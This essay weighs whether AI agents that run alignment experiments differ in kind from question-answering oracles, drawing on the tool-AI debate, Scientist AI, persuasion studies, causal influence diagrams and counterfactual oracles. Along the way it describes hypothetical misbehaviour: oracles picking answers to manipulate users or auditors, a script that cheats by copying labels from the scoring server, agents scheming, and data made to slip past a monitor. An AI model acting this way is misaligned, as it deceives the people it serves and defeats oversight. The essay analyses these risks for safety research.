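# Does an AI that runs alignment experiments differ in kind from one that only answers questions?

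## Oracles, AI researchers and the question between them

An oracle AI is a system whose only permitted output is answers to questions, so it affects the world only when somebody uses an answer. An automated alignment researcher, or AAR, is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little or no step-by-step human direction. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend, and a typical experiment trains a model in some new way and measures how its behaviour changes. Both an oracle and an AAR can propose the same experiment, but the AAR also carries it out by direct execution, meaning that its own commands change files and models without a person typing them in.

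People disagree about how much it matters that an AI can run experiments as well as answer questions. It may be a difference in kind, in which case the old arguments about oracles, which only answer questions, stop applying once a system can run experiments. Or it may matter less, because an oracle's answers already change the world through the people who read them.

### Why people proposed oracles

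The name "oracle AI" came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the wiki entry *Oracle AI* on the discussion forum LessWrong. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), an early detailed treatment, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They were worried about superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, which would have great power to steer the future towards its goals, even flawed ones. Making such a system safe in general had proved harder than expected. Making an oracle safe looked like a narrower problem, though they found plenty of difficulties there too.

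Part of the appeal of oracles was that they seemed easier to confine, since a system with one output channel has only one channel to guard. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists the measures people had suggested: isolating the machine physically, letting it answer only yes or no, running it in a simulated world where its keepers can watch it, and resetting it after each question so that it cannot manipulate its user over many conversations. These measures suit a system that only answers questions, but they are much harder to apply to one that needs files, processors and a network to do its job.

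The other attraction was help with the larger problem. Nobody knew how to build an independent, superintelligent agent with goals compatible with human values, but an oracle might be able to explain how. Sarma and Hay describe this as a way to get round the immediate need for a solution and as a resource for designing the autonomous systems that would come later. So the oracle had a job in alignment research from the start, as an adviser. (Sarma and Hay also note a weaker sense of the word, in which an oracle is a module that a larger system queries about one subject, as a program might call on computer algebra software. Here "oracle" always means a whole system that only answers.)

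Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the oracle with other forms, or "castes", of advanced AI. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue aims that may be long-range. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom saw little point in a genie under strong physical containment, because its keepers could deny it physical access and ask for blueprints instead of actions. He also thought that each caste could more or less emulate the others, which would give them the same capabilities but different approaches to control. He was wary of assuming that the oracle must be the safest. In his scheme, an AAR that takes a research problem, works on it and reports back is a genie, though he thought the difference between genies and sovereigns was slight.

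Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes the general hope behind these approaches, which is that if AI is confined to information and inference, and people approve and execute every action, the results will be equally intelligent without the risk. Gwern rejects this, arguing that systems that act for themselves will be more intelligent and worth more money.

### Automated alignment researchers

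Systems that fit the definition of an AAR have existed since 2026. In a trial at the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model an open research problem and no prescribed workflow. The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models, analysed the results and shared their findings with each other, and by the study's own measure they did much better than the human baseline. By August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had set agents running a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor,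 and repeated the process to raise its benchmark scores. In October, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, asked a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still get past a monitor that screens for such data.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches where this could lead. Many copies of one generation of agent work alongside human researchers on alignment techniques for the next. Together they estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly working against its developers). If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy the new agent, which then helps assess its own successor. With each round, people hand over a larger share of the research. The people who proposed oracles also wanted to use them to design safe successors, but they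 expected humans to do the experiments.

### Five arrangements for one experiment

The problem that Wen and colleagues set their agents also works as a running example. A small language model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), plays the teacher. It looks at pairs of chat replies and labels one of each pair as better, and it makes many mistakes. A larger model, with four billion parameters, plays the student. A script fine-tunes the student on the teacher's labels, meaning that it continues the student's training on this narrow set of data. The aim is a student that outperforms its teacher, because one day people may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

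PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a performance on test data not used in training, and the ceiling is the student's performance when trained on correct labels. In an invented example, a teacher at 60 per cent, a ceiling of 80 per cent and a student at 70 per cent give a PGR of 0.5. One fine-tuning run takes less than two hours.

The result depends mainly on how training handles the bad labels. One method the agents came up with trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on the whole set at half the learning rate, so that the noisy examples disturb less of what the student has already learned. An idea like this can get from an AI to the student in at least five ways.

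| Arrangement | Who writes the code | Who reads it first | Who starts it | What it can touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI gives advice and a person writes the code | The person | The person, while writing | The person | Whatever the person's account can reach |
| 2. The AI writes code, which a person reads and runs | The AI | The person | The person | Whatever the person's account can reach |
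| 3. A person runs the AI's code unread | The AI | Nobody | The person, or the AI with the person's leave | Whatever the person's account can reach |
| 4. The AI runs its code in a sandbox | The AI | Nobody, as a rule | The AI | The sandbox, and any openings its builders left |
| 5. The AI runs its code with access to outside systems | The AI | Nobody, as a rule | The AI | Outside systems too: the internet, shared computers, other people's data |

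A sandbox is a computing environment separated from other systems to confine the effects of what runs in it. How well it does this depends on its connections to those systems. Wen and colleagues gave each agent its own sandbox and removed the correct labels, but they still had to connect each sandbox to a remote server that scored the agent's predictions, a forum where agents posted findings, and a code store. They kept the important logs outside the sandboxes so that agents could not accidentally delete them.

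The rows run from the AI doing least to the AI doing most, and ranking them by danger would give a different order. A script that a researcher runs unread on a work computer has the researcher's own permissions, so it could overwrite stored models, read private files or send data over the network. The same script in a good sandbox could do none of these things. Arrangement 3 is also awkward because its AI has only produced text in reply to a request, as an oracle does, yet the computer runs commands that no person has read.

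One system can also belong in two rows at once. After the trial, Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure (the gain was too small to tell from noise). The agents had been executors in a sandbox when they worked on the four-billion-parameter student, but for Sonnet 4 they were advisers, and people decided what to do with their advice.

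### What a difference in kind would be

An oracle and an AAR differ in kind if one always has a property that matters for safety and the other always lacks it. They differ in degree if one only has more of something they both have.

Several obvious candidates fail this test. Writing code does not separate the two, because an oracle can answer a question with a complete training script. Intelligence does not separate them either, because the same Claude model could fill every row of the table, and if Bostrom was right about emulation, the same is true of far stronger systems. The property must therefore belong to the arrangement around the model. Some properties of that arrangement divide the two cleanly but have no bearing on safety, such as the difference in format between text sent to a chat window and text sent to a command line. Others matter a good deal but differ only in degree. The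 nine agents worked a combined 800 hours within five days and did far more experimenting than two people could have done in that time, but a patient researcher with an oracle could have run the same experiments over a longer period.

The word "always" makes this standard stricter than everyday talk about kinds. The strictness is useful because, under a looser standard, either side could win by picking its examples, for instance by comparing a chatbot that recommends recipes with an agent acting freely on the internet.

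A difference in degree can still be large. Running ten unread scripts a year differs only in degree from running ten thousand a day, but a sensible safety team would treat the two differently. The classification affects how far evidence about one system applies to the other. If the difference is one of kind, a well-founded argument that an oracle is safe doesn't support the claim that an AAR is safe, even when both use the same model. If it is one of degree, the argument still applies with updated numbers, until one of them becomes too large for the argument to hold.

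### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. Does the output have effects? Did the system choose the output for its effects? Does a person approve or block those effects before they occur?

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) observe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even under perfect containment, "the AI can affect the world through its answers". In the running example, a researcher who follows the advice about confident labels trains a different student than she otherwise would have. An answer that nobody reads or acts on may have no significant effects, but people build oracles to get answers they can use.

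Selection by effect means choosing an output for what it will cause rather than because it is true. "Train on the confident half first" might be the AI's best estimate of what raises the score, or it might equally be the sentence most likely to persuade the researcher to give the AI more computing time. The words are the same either way, so reading them more carefully does not help. Restricting a system to answers does not settle whether it selects by effect. Bostrom allowed that an oracle could be an agent with its own aims that acts only through its answers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of the oracle proposal, held that a system needs goals even to decide how to think. An AAR selects by effect openly, trying training methods and keeping those that raise the PGR. Its designers want that effect, so the worry is about effects that nobody asked for.

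The question about a person's decision has the least clear-cut answers. In arrangements 1 and 2, a person sees the content before deciding. In arrangement 3, a person decides to go ahead without knowing what will happen. With an AAR, the decision comes earlier and covers more, because people choose the problem, the sandbox and the measure of success, and the agent makes the choices after that. Chen and colleagues consider this a safety advantage for the problems they picked, because a benchmark fixed in advance, rather than a fallible human judge, determines whether a remedy works. Prior approval is not limited to oracles, since, as Bostrom pointed out, a genie or a sovereign could also describe an action before taking it. *Superintelligence 15* cautions that such a preview has to be a summary, so a system that misunderstands what people value, and does not know where it goes wrong, will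 not know which details to mention.

The same summary sorts the castes along two axes, goal-directedness and human oversight, which are close to selection by effect and prior decision. It treats the two as broad substitutes, since the more people direct a machine, the less it has to direct itself. The two questions probably seem like one because their answers change together in familiar cases, but they can have different answers. Suppose an AI continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate books about them, with no aim of bringing anything about. The books have effects, and no person approves them first, but nothing in them was chosen to produce a result. A manipulative oracle is the reverse case, because a person reads every answer and freely decides what to do about it, but the system picked the answer to get that decision.

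## The argument that an answer is already an action

Some critics of oracles argue that answering a question is already a way of acting, so an AI that runs its own alignment experiments does what an oracle already did, with one fewer person involved. The dispute goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explained why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a charity that worked on making advanced AI safe. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained, among other things, that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool.

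### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. He wrote that Google Maps has no quantity of its own to maximise, so it has no reason to trick the user.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two programs with the same first step. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the best action, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions also score well. Karnofsky thought that programmers can separate the two steps in most software, and can therefore write the second one as a summary. The computer Watson, for example, had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*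 as an agent, speaking its answers aloud, but it could as easily have displayed its top candidates with their scores.

Karnofsky's tool had no aims, unlike the oracles he had read about. Those either had aims of their own, which people hoped to keep them from achieving by confining them to a box, or were carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. His tool could misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. He did not deny that a tool's output has effects, since people follow the route a map program shows them. But he argued that the tool does not pick its words for their effect on the reader, and that a person decides what happens next.

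Some people objected to Karnofsky that a capable tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool would treat its data, D, as fixed. If more data would help, it could recommend a way to collect them, and people could review the recommendation. Once the recommendations had proved reliable in some domain, people could start to skip parts of the review. The same reasoning applies to alignment experiments, since they are a way of gathering data. In the running example, Karnofsky's tool would propose the fine-tuning run and a person would start it, but after enough good proposals the AI might be allowed to start runs itself. His scheme therefore contains a gradual path from advising on experiments to running them.

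### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He started from a sketch that Karnofsky had written in his dialogue with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute; GiveWell's transcript of their talks carries the title *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). The sketch is a short program that does four things:

1. It turns the user's request into a utility function U, a rule that gives every outcome a score.
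2. It goes through every possible action a, predicts the outcome f(a, D) from the data, and scores that outcome.
3. It keeps the action with the highest score.
4. It reports that action to the user.

In symbols, the program finds

a\* = the action a that maximises U(f(a, D))

and then runs report(a\*). An agent would run execute(a\*) instead, so all of the promised safety lies in the last line.

Yudkowsky's first objection was that no program can go through every possible action. Even Google Maps uses shortcuts instead of checking every route, and some of the faster route planners only guarantee a route within a known factor of the best. The route shown therefore depends on the search method as well as on how the planner scores routes. He expected this to matter far more for general problems, where the answer would depend partly on what was easy for the system to invent. The Rubik's Cube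 shows how hard such searches are. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that outdid people at this sort of problem would have to do original research and write its own code. Internally, it would look much like an agent, even if it ended by printing a plan.

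Yudkowsky then turned to how the AI reports its answer, which Karnofsky had treated as a simple matter of display. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a search tree of billions of move sequences. A planning oracle might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and humans might be unable to verify that the protein folds as predicted. After a dozen answers they had to take on faith, users would ask for plans they could understand.

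That request changes the problem. To give an understandable answer, the system needs some way of telling which explanations people understand. Yudkowsky put this formally: the system models the user and the universe, predicts how closely the user's beliefs would correspond to the universe, and on that basis chooses "from among possible explanation-actions". He gave this in words, but it has the same shape as the formula above:

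e\* = the explanation e that maximises match(B(e), W)

Here B(e) stands for the beliefs the user would hold after hearing the explanation e, and W for the world as the system models it. The explanation takes the place of the action, and it acts on the user's mind. An oracle that works this way chooses every explanation by its effect, even if the only effect it seeks is the user's understanding.

Yudkowsky borrowed an example of how this could go wrong from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that the patient will soon die, unavoidably, and that the report is 99.999 per cent reliable. It predicts that the patient will respond by committing suicide. The disease is then gone, the cure cost nothing, and the prediction was accurate. (The prediction is accurate partly because the patient hears it. *Underspecification of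 Oracle AI* proposes "consequence-blind" oracles, which ignore the effects of their own predictions, to remove the incentive.)

Other scoring rules did not look safer to him. If the system scored only how good the final outcome was, it might say something false because acting on the falsehood would lead to an outcome it rated highly. If it scored how happy the user was, it would have an incentive to persuade the user to take drugs. He did not claim that any of these failures was certain, but he argued that nobody had turned the English phrase "just make suggestions" into mathematics that does what the phrase implies.

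The disease example is weaker evidence than it may seem. An oracle that scored only accuracy would have no special reason to give the patient the lethal answer, because many other answers are also accurate. The lethal answer wins because the system also counts the disease as cured at no cost, so it is scoring its own reply by what the patient will do. Karnofsky's sketch can also be read as a search over treatments followed by a separate routine that prints the result, in which case the reply is not part of the search.

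Karnofsky pressed this point in a comment below the reply. He proposed using the equations of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent, only to compute a policy. A fixed algorithm with no utility function would print the policy in readable form, and another would answer questions about the policy's effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, carry it out by other means, and automate more only after many good results. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can only be given goals about its own sense data, and that its users would have no idea how it represents the outside world. He also doubted that a system with an alien, superhuman way of planning could tell people what to do without considering which statements they would understand or misunderstand.

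The disagreement is about whether a fixed routine can make a plan intelligible. It plainly can for a road route, and it probably can for the fine-tuning script in the running example, since a researcher can read a script that trains on the most confident labels first. Yudkowsky's argument gets stronger as plans become harder for people to follow, and he was writing about systems far more capable than their users. Chat models complicate both men's arguments. They have no separate display routine that a programmer could set to "tool", and companies train them partly on people's ratings of their replies, which rewards wording for its effect on the rater.

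### What a person in the middle adds

Yudkowsky stopped short of the view that answering and acting are equivalent. He wrote that he had given a good deal of thought to "what is being gained, and how much is being gained" when a person approves an AI's suggestion, but he had not made much progress on saying it precisely. His wording implies that something is gained. He thought a specialist should work out how the risk of routing plans through people compares with the risk of letting a system act, and he listed unapproved action as a further comparison.

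One possible benefit of limiting an AI to answering questions is that outsiders can check a simple rule. In *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, Steven Byrnes (2019) suggested the rule that artificial general intelligences may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen". He argued that auditors would have at least a chance of verifying this, but would have much more trouble judging whether an agent's impact was low enough. He also thought that a rogue employee would find it harder to turn an oracle into a free-roaming agent than to remove the restraints from an existing agent.

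One commenter objected that the effects don't stop at the pixels, because changing the screen also changes the electromagnetic field around the monitor and then the nerve cells of whoever is reading. Byrnes replied that his post assumed people had already solved the problem of building honest oracles, and argued only that such oracles were worth having. Another commenter thought that having people technically in the loop might make little practical difference, since companies and governments gain from removing them where speed matters, as in high-frequency trading. In 2022, Byrnes added a note that the post no longer reflected his thinking.

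The objection about nerve cells is correct but does little to undermine the rule, which was never meant to stop a screen from affecting its reader. A more serious weakness is that the rule does not require anyone to understand what the screen shows. A researcher who copies a script off the screen and runs it without reading it still follows the rule.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal and the research institute Mila, has since proposed a way to build the system that Karnofsky had in mind. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues warn against the race to build general-purpose agents and offer an alternative they call Scientist AI. It has two parts: a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions. Given a question and its context,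 the system would output the probability that an answer is true or that an event will happen.

The proposal centres on a training objective with a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so extra computing power should bring the system closer to them. The paper contrasts this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. The hard guarantee holds only in the limit, and a real system would only approximate the solution. The paper suggests using the system to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people build more capable AI safely. According to the paper, the system could also design experiments without being an agent, which would place it in the first of the five arrangements, with a person writing the code.

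The paper acknowledges that the system's answers could affect the world. Its executive summary discusses forecasts that influence the election they are about, and proposes having the system answer as though it did not exist or could not affect the world. A second copy could check each answer and withhold any that would influence events in ways that break ethical guidelines. The paper also describes how a user could turn the system into an agent by asking what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, telling the system what happened, and asking again. To guard against this, the paper relies on further guardrails, security around the system, and law. It still claims that the system would not choose answers in order to bring something about, and that this makes understanding "intrinsically safer than acting".

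According to Robert Wiblin's interview with him, Bengio now believes that developers can turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If he is right, people's safety depends more on how the predictor arrives at its answers than on whether the surrounding system carries out commands.

### The claim that any oracle you use is an agent

The executive summary was also posted on LessWrong, where the comments contain the strongest version of the claim that answering is acting. One commenter wrote that if people plan to do the experiments Scientist AI suggests, or to "act on any advice it gives in any way, then it's an agent". A reply objected that whether something is an agent depends on its training, not its use. Someone else wondered whether a model that isn't an agent by itself might form one in combination with the way people use it.

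mattmacdermott then separated two claims that the others had been mixing. (Matt MacDermott is one of the paper's authors, though the commenter said that the paper's arguments represented Bengio's views more than his own.) The modest claim is that people can turn an oracle into an agent, and he accepted it. The strong claim is that there is no middle ground: either nobody acts on the oracle's outputs, or it is as much an agent as any other system. He thought that this was clearly false.

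Powerful agents are worrying, he argues, because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes even when people try to prevent them. If readers are going to react differently, such a system has to produce a different output. An oracle's outputs depend on a criterion, "something like truth", that has nothing to do with how readers react, so a different reaction to the same answer leads to a different outcome.

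In an invented case, two researchers ask an AI whether training on the confident half of the labels raises the student's score. The first will give the AI more computing time if the answer is yes, and the second will file the answer away. A truthful oracle tells both of them the same thing. A system that is after computing time has a reason to tell the first researcher yes whatever the facts are, but has no such reason with the second. The oracle's answers and this system's answers both have effects, and in both cases a person decides what to do. The strong claim leaves out whether the system chooses its answers for their effects, which is where the two differ.

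MacDermott assumed that the builders had succeeded in making the oracle to specification, and he set aside predictions that make themselves true. The first assumption matters a lot. LessWrong's entry on oracles gives an older argument about an oracle that is an intelligent agent with goals. The entry concludes that such an oracle is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones, since it could have a deep impact even through a limited channel. The two positions are consistent because they describe different machines, and which one fits a given system depends on how that system chooses its answers.

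How a system was trained may offer some evidence of that. MacDermott proposed a scale that rates a system as more likely to be a dangerous agent if its training depends more on outcomes, covers longer periods, gives tighter feedback, and puts more of the world between the model and the result. A system trained to raise a company's share price over many years would be near the top. Current language models, trained by reinforcement learning on shorter tasks, would be well below it, and a system scored directly on its outputs would be at the bottom.

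The paper's main critic in the thread accepted the scale but thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The paper contrasts a chess program, which prefers winning, with a classifier, which merely learns from observations. The critic replied that anyone could train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality, and that relabelling its output as moves would make it a chess player. The critic also thought it was easy to turn an oracle into an agent by accident, because any consistent process leading from its outputs to the world would be enough.

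### Putting the oracle's code into a robot

A commenter responded to MacDermott's reply on this point. The commenter said people would probably be fine if they linked an oracle's answers to the world by some random process, but many want to use the answers in obvious ways, such as asking what code to put into a robot and then putting it in. Could an oracle trained only to be truthful exert pressure on the world when people use it so directly?

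An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could still propose a harmful plan, because some questions have optimised plans as their true answers. Suppose a researcher asks it which training script would give the student the highest score. If a script that quietly copied the correct labels from the scoring server would score higher than any honest method, then that script is the truthful answer. The oracle has no interest in the score, but the researcher's question supplied the goal, and a thorough search for the answer would find the script. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives a similar case, in which a Scientist AI asked how to cure cancer might truthfully list steps that include building an AI agent to do it.

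Restricting the form of an AI's answers does not prevent them from containing plans. The LessWrong commenter spenser n imagined a user who gets a harmful program from a yes/no oracle by asking whether each bit is 1. A ten-kilobyte program would take about 80,000 questions, which a script could easily ask. Ediz Ucar wrote in an Alignment Forum comment that a perfect oracle, combined with a system that asks it for the optimal action and has access to things that can affect the real world, behaves like a highly capable agent.

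This rejoinder refutes any claim that truthfulness makes an oracle's answers safe to carry out. It does not save the strong claim, because a difference remains in what happens when someone interferes. The truthful oracle's script was selected to raise the score, so it may have bad side effects, but the oracle's answers were not selected to stop the researcher from reading the script and throwing it away. MacDermott thought that wiring an oracle into a loop with its environment could produce dangerous agency, and that asking it for a plan was much less worrying. His opponent found the second point plausible but not certain, and they did not discuss it further in the thread.

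So the rejoinder depends mostly on whether a person decides before the effects occur, and on how much that person knows. Someone who reads the script before running it might notice that it copies the labels.

### How far answers alone can move people

A reader provides less protection if the answer can also change the reader's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI can change people's minds, in four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. Persuasion was the shift in ratings relative to a control group that chatted with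 an AI about something non-political.

The debaters recruited to oppose the AI had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves, and the best persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement against the control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
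| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

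The fourth experiment, which tested behaviour, had participants talk with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Those who talked with the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI only produced text, and participants made the transfers themselves.

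These results are good evidence that answers alone can have sizeable effects. They are much weaker evidence on whether an ordinary oracle chooses its answers for their effects, because the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. They do show what an oracle could achieve if it chose answers that way. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that misaligned systems could sway their auditors, and a misleading safety assessment would be one way to do it. Long replies full of specific claims can also persuade when the AI has no hidden aim, and people want such replies from a research adviser.

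Researchers are probably harder to persuade than these participants, who were paid to answer online surveys about issues that no quick test could settle. A researcher who doubts a claim about confident labels can train the student and check the score. But prior knowledge gave only modest protection in the opinion experiments, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

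The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the opinion conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, people who had talked with the AI were not detectably more generous in a new donation decision than those who had talked with canvassers. But people can act before the effects fade. Participants in the fourth experiment donated immediately after the conversation, and a researcher can start a training run just as quickly.

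## Formal models of what an answer can do

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to change people's minds. Formal models cover an oracle that has no such instruction and is rewarded only for being right. Such a system can still gain by influencing the people who read its answers, and the models help identify when.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for decisions, the reward that the decision-maker tries to maximise, and other relevant facts. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, except that an arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker knows that fact when choosing. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of software that recommends how many calories a user should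 eat. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the reward. Physical activity affects fitness, but the software can't observe that activity, so it has to rely on the step count from a fitness tracker.

The diagram helps identify which parts of the world the system would gain from controlling. A system has an "intervention incentive" on a node if it could get a higher expected reward by setting that node as well as making its own decision. The test is whether a chain of arrows leads from the node to the reward once the arrows that bring the decision-maker useless information are deleted. Without a chain there is no incentive, but a chain shows only that the incentive exists for at least some probabilities and rewards that fit the diagram.

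For a question-answering system, the diagram has four nodes: the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. An arrow runs from the answer to the world, because people read the answer and act on it. Another runs from the world to the reward, because events determine whether the answer was correct. The system therefore has an incentive to influence the world and can do so through its answer.

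Any oracle with readers has an arrow from its answer to the world, but not every oracle has an arrow from the affected world to the correct answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that in ordinary supervised learning, the system's answers do not affect the process that produces the correct labels. A system trained this way has no incentive to influence the world, and after release it keeps acting as if its answers had no effect on what is correct, even if they do. The incentive appears when the correct answer is recorded only after people have reacted to the prediction, as when a stock forecast is scored on the price after its readers have traded.

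In alignment research, an oracle may or may not have an incentive to influence the researcher, depending on how its developers score it. Suppose it predicts how much of the performance gap a training method will recover. If its developers score the prediction against experiments that finished before anyone asked, the oracle gains nothing by influencing the researcher. If they score it against the experiment she runs after reading the answer, a confident prediction might make her tune the method harder, and the better result would then confirm the prediction.

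### A forecast that makes itself true

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) is about forecasts that change the probability of the event they predict. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. This guarantee assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

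Their example is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

They count a forecast as honest if it matches the chance of a run after readers have heard it. Three forecasts pass: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. To see which forecast pays best, take the quadratic rule, a standard proper scoring rule. A forecast p earns, on average,

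2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)²

where q is the actual chance of a run. Putting f(p) in place of q gives these results:

| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run once readers react | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.89 |

The highest-scoring forecast is that a run is certain, and issuing it gives the bank a 95 per cent chance of a run. An AI with no aim of harming the bank would still score best with this forecast, because near-certain events are easier to score well on and the forecast can make the run nearly certain.

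The problem in the bank example also arises elsewhere. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast is honest and a different forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. For yes/no questions, if the forecast has limited influence, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as they like. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Even a perfectly honest forecaster would still have to choose between announcing 10 per cent and announcing 90, with very different results for the bank.

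These results assume a forecaster that knows how readers will react and chooses its forecast with that in mind. Some training methods don't produce this behaviour. If developers repeatedly retrain a system on the outcomes that followed its last forecasts, treating those outcomes as given, it can settle on an honest forecast. So the same scoring rule can be harmless or harmful depending on whether the system accounts for its own influence.

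### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to remove the incentive even under pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest reward by escaping, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that an automated system can measure later, such as a company's profit.
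2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. A random device occasionally triggers an "erasure", which hides the answer.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automated system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity being predicted, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. Since only erased answers are rewarded, the oracle does best by reporting what it expects F to be if nobody reads its answer, and that value can't depend on the answer. In the diagram, erasing the answer removes the arrow from the answer to the world, and fixing the reward at zero removes the arrows into the reward. The oracle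 therefore can't increase its reward by influencing the world through its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6, the counterfactual oracle learns to forecast 6, and the company then earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle scored on actual profits could forecast 10.5 and be exactly right, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence profits, but it forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which can be well off when people pay attention to forecasts.

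The design also works only for questions whose outcomes will be checked even when the answer stays hidden. An oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work, for example, learns nothing useful unless somebody tests the treatment anyway. After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world that the second one's answer has changed.

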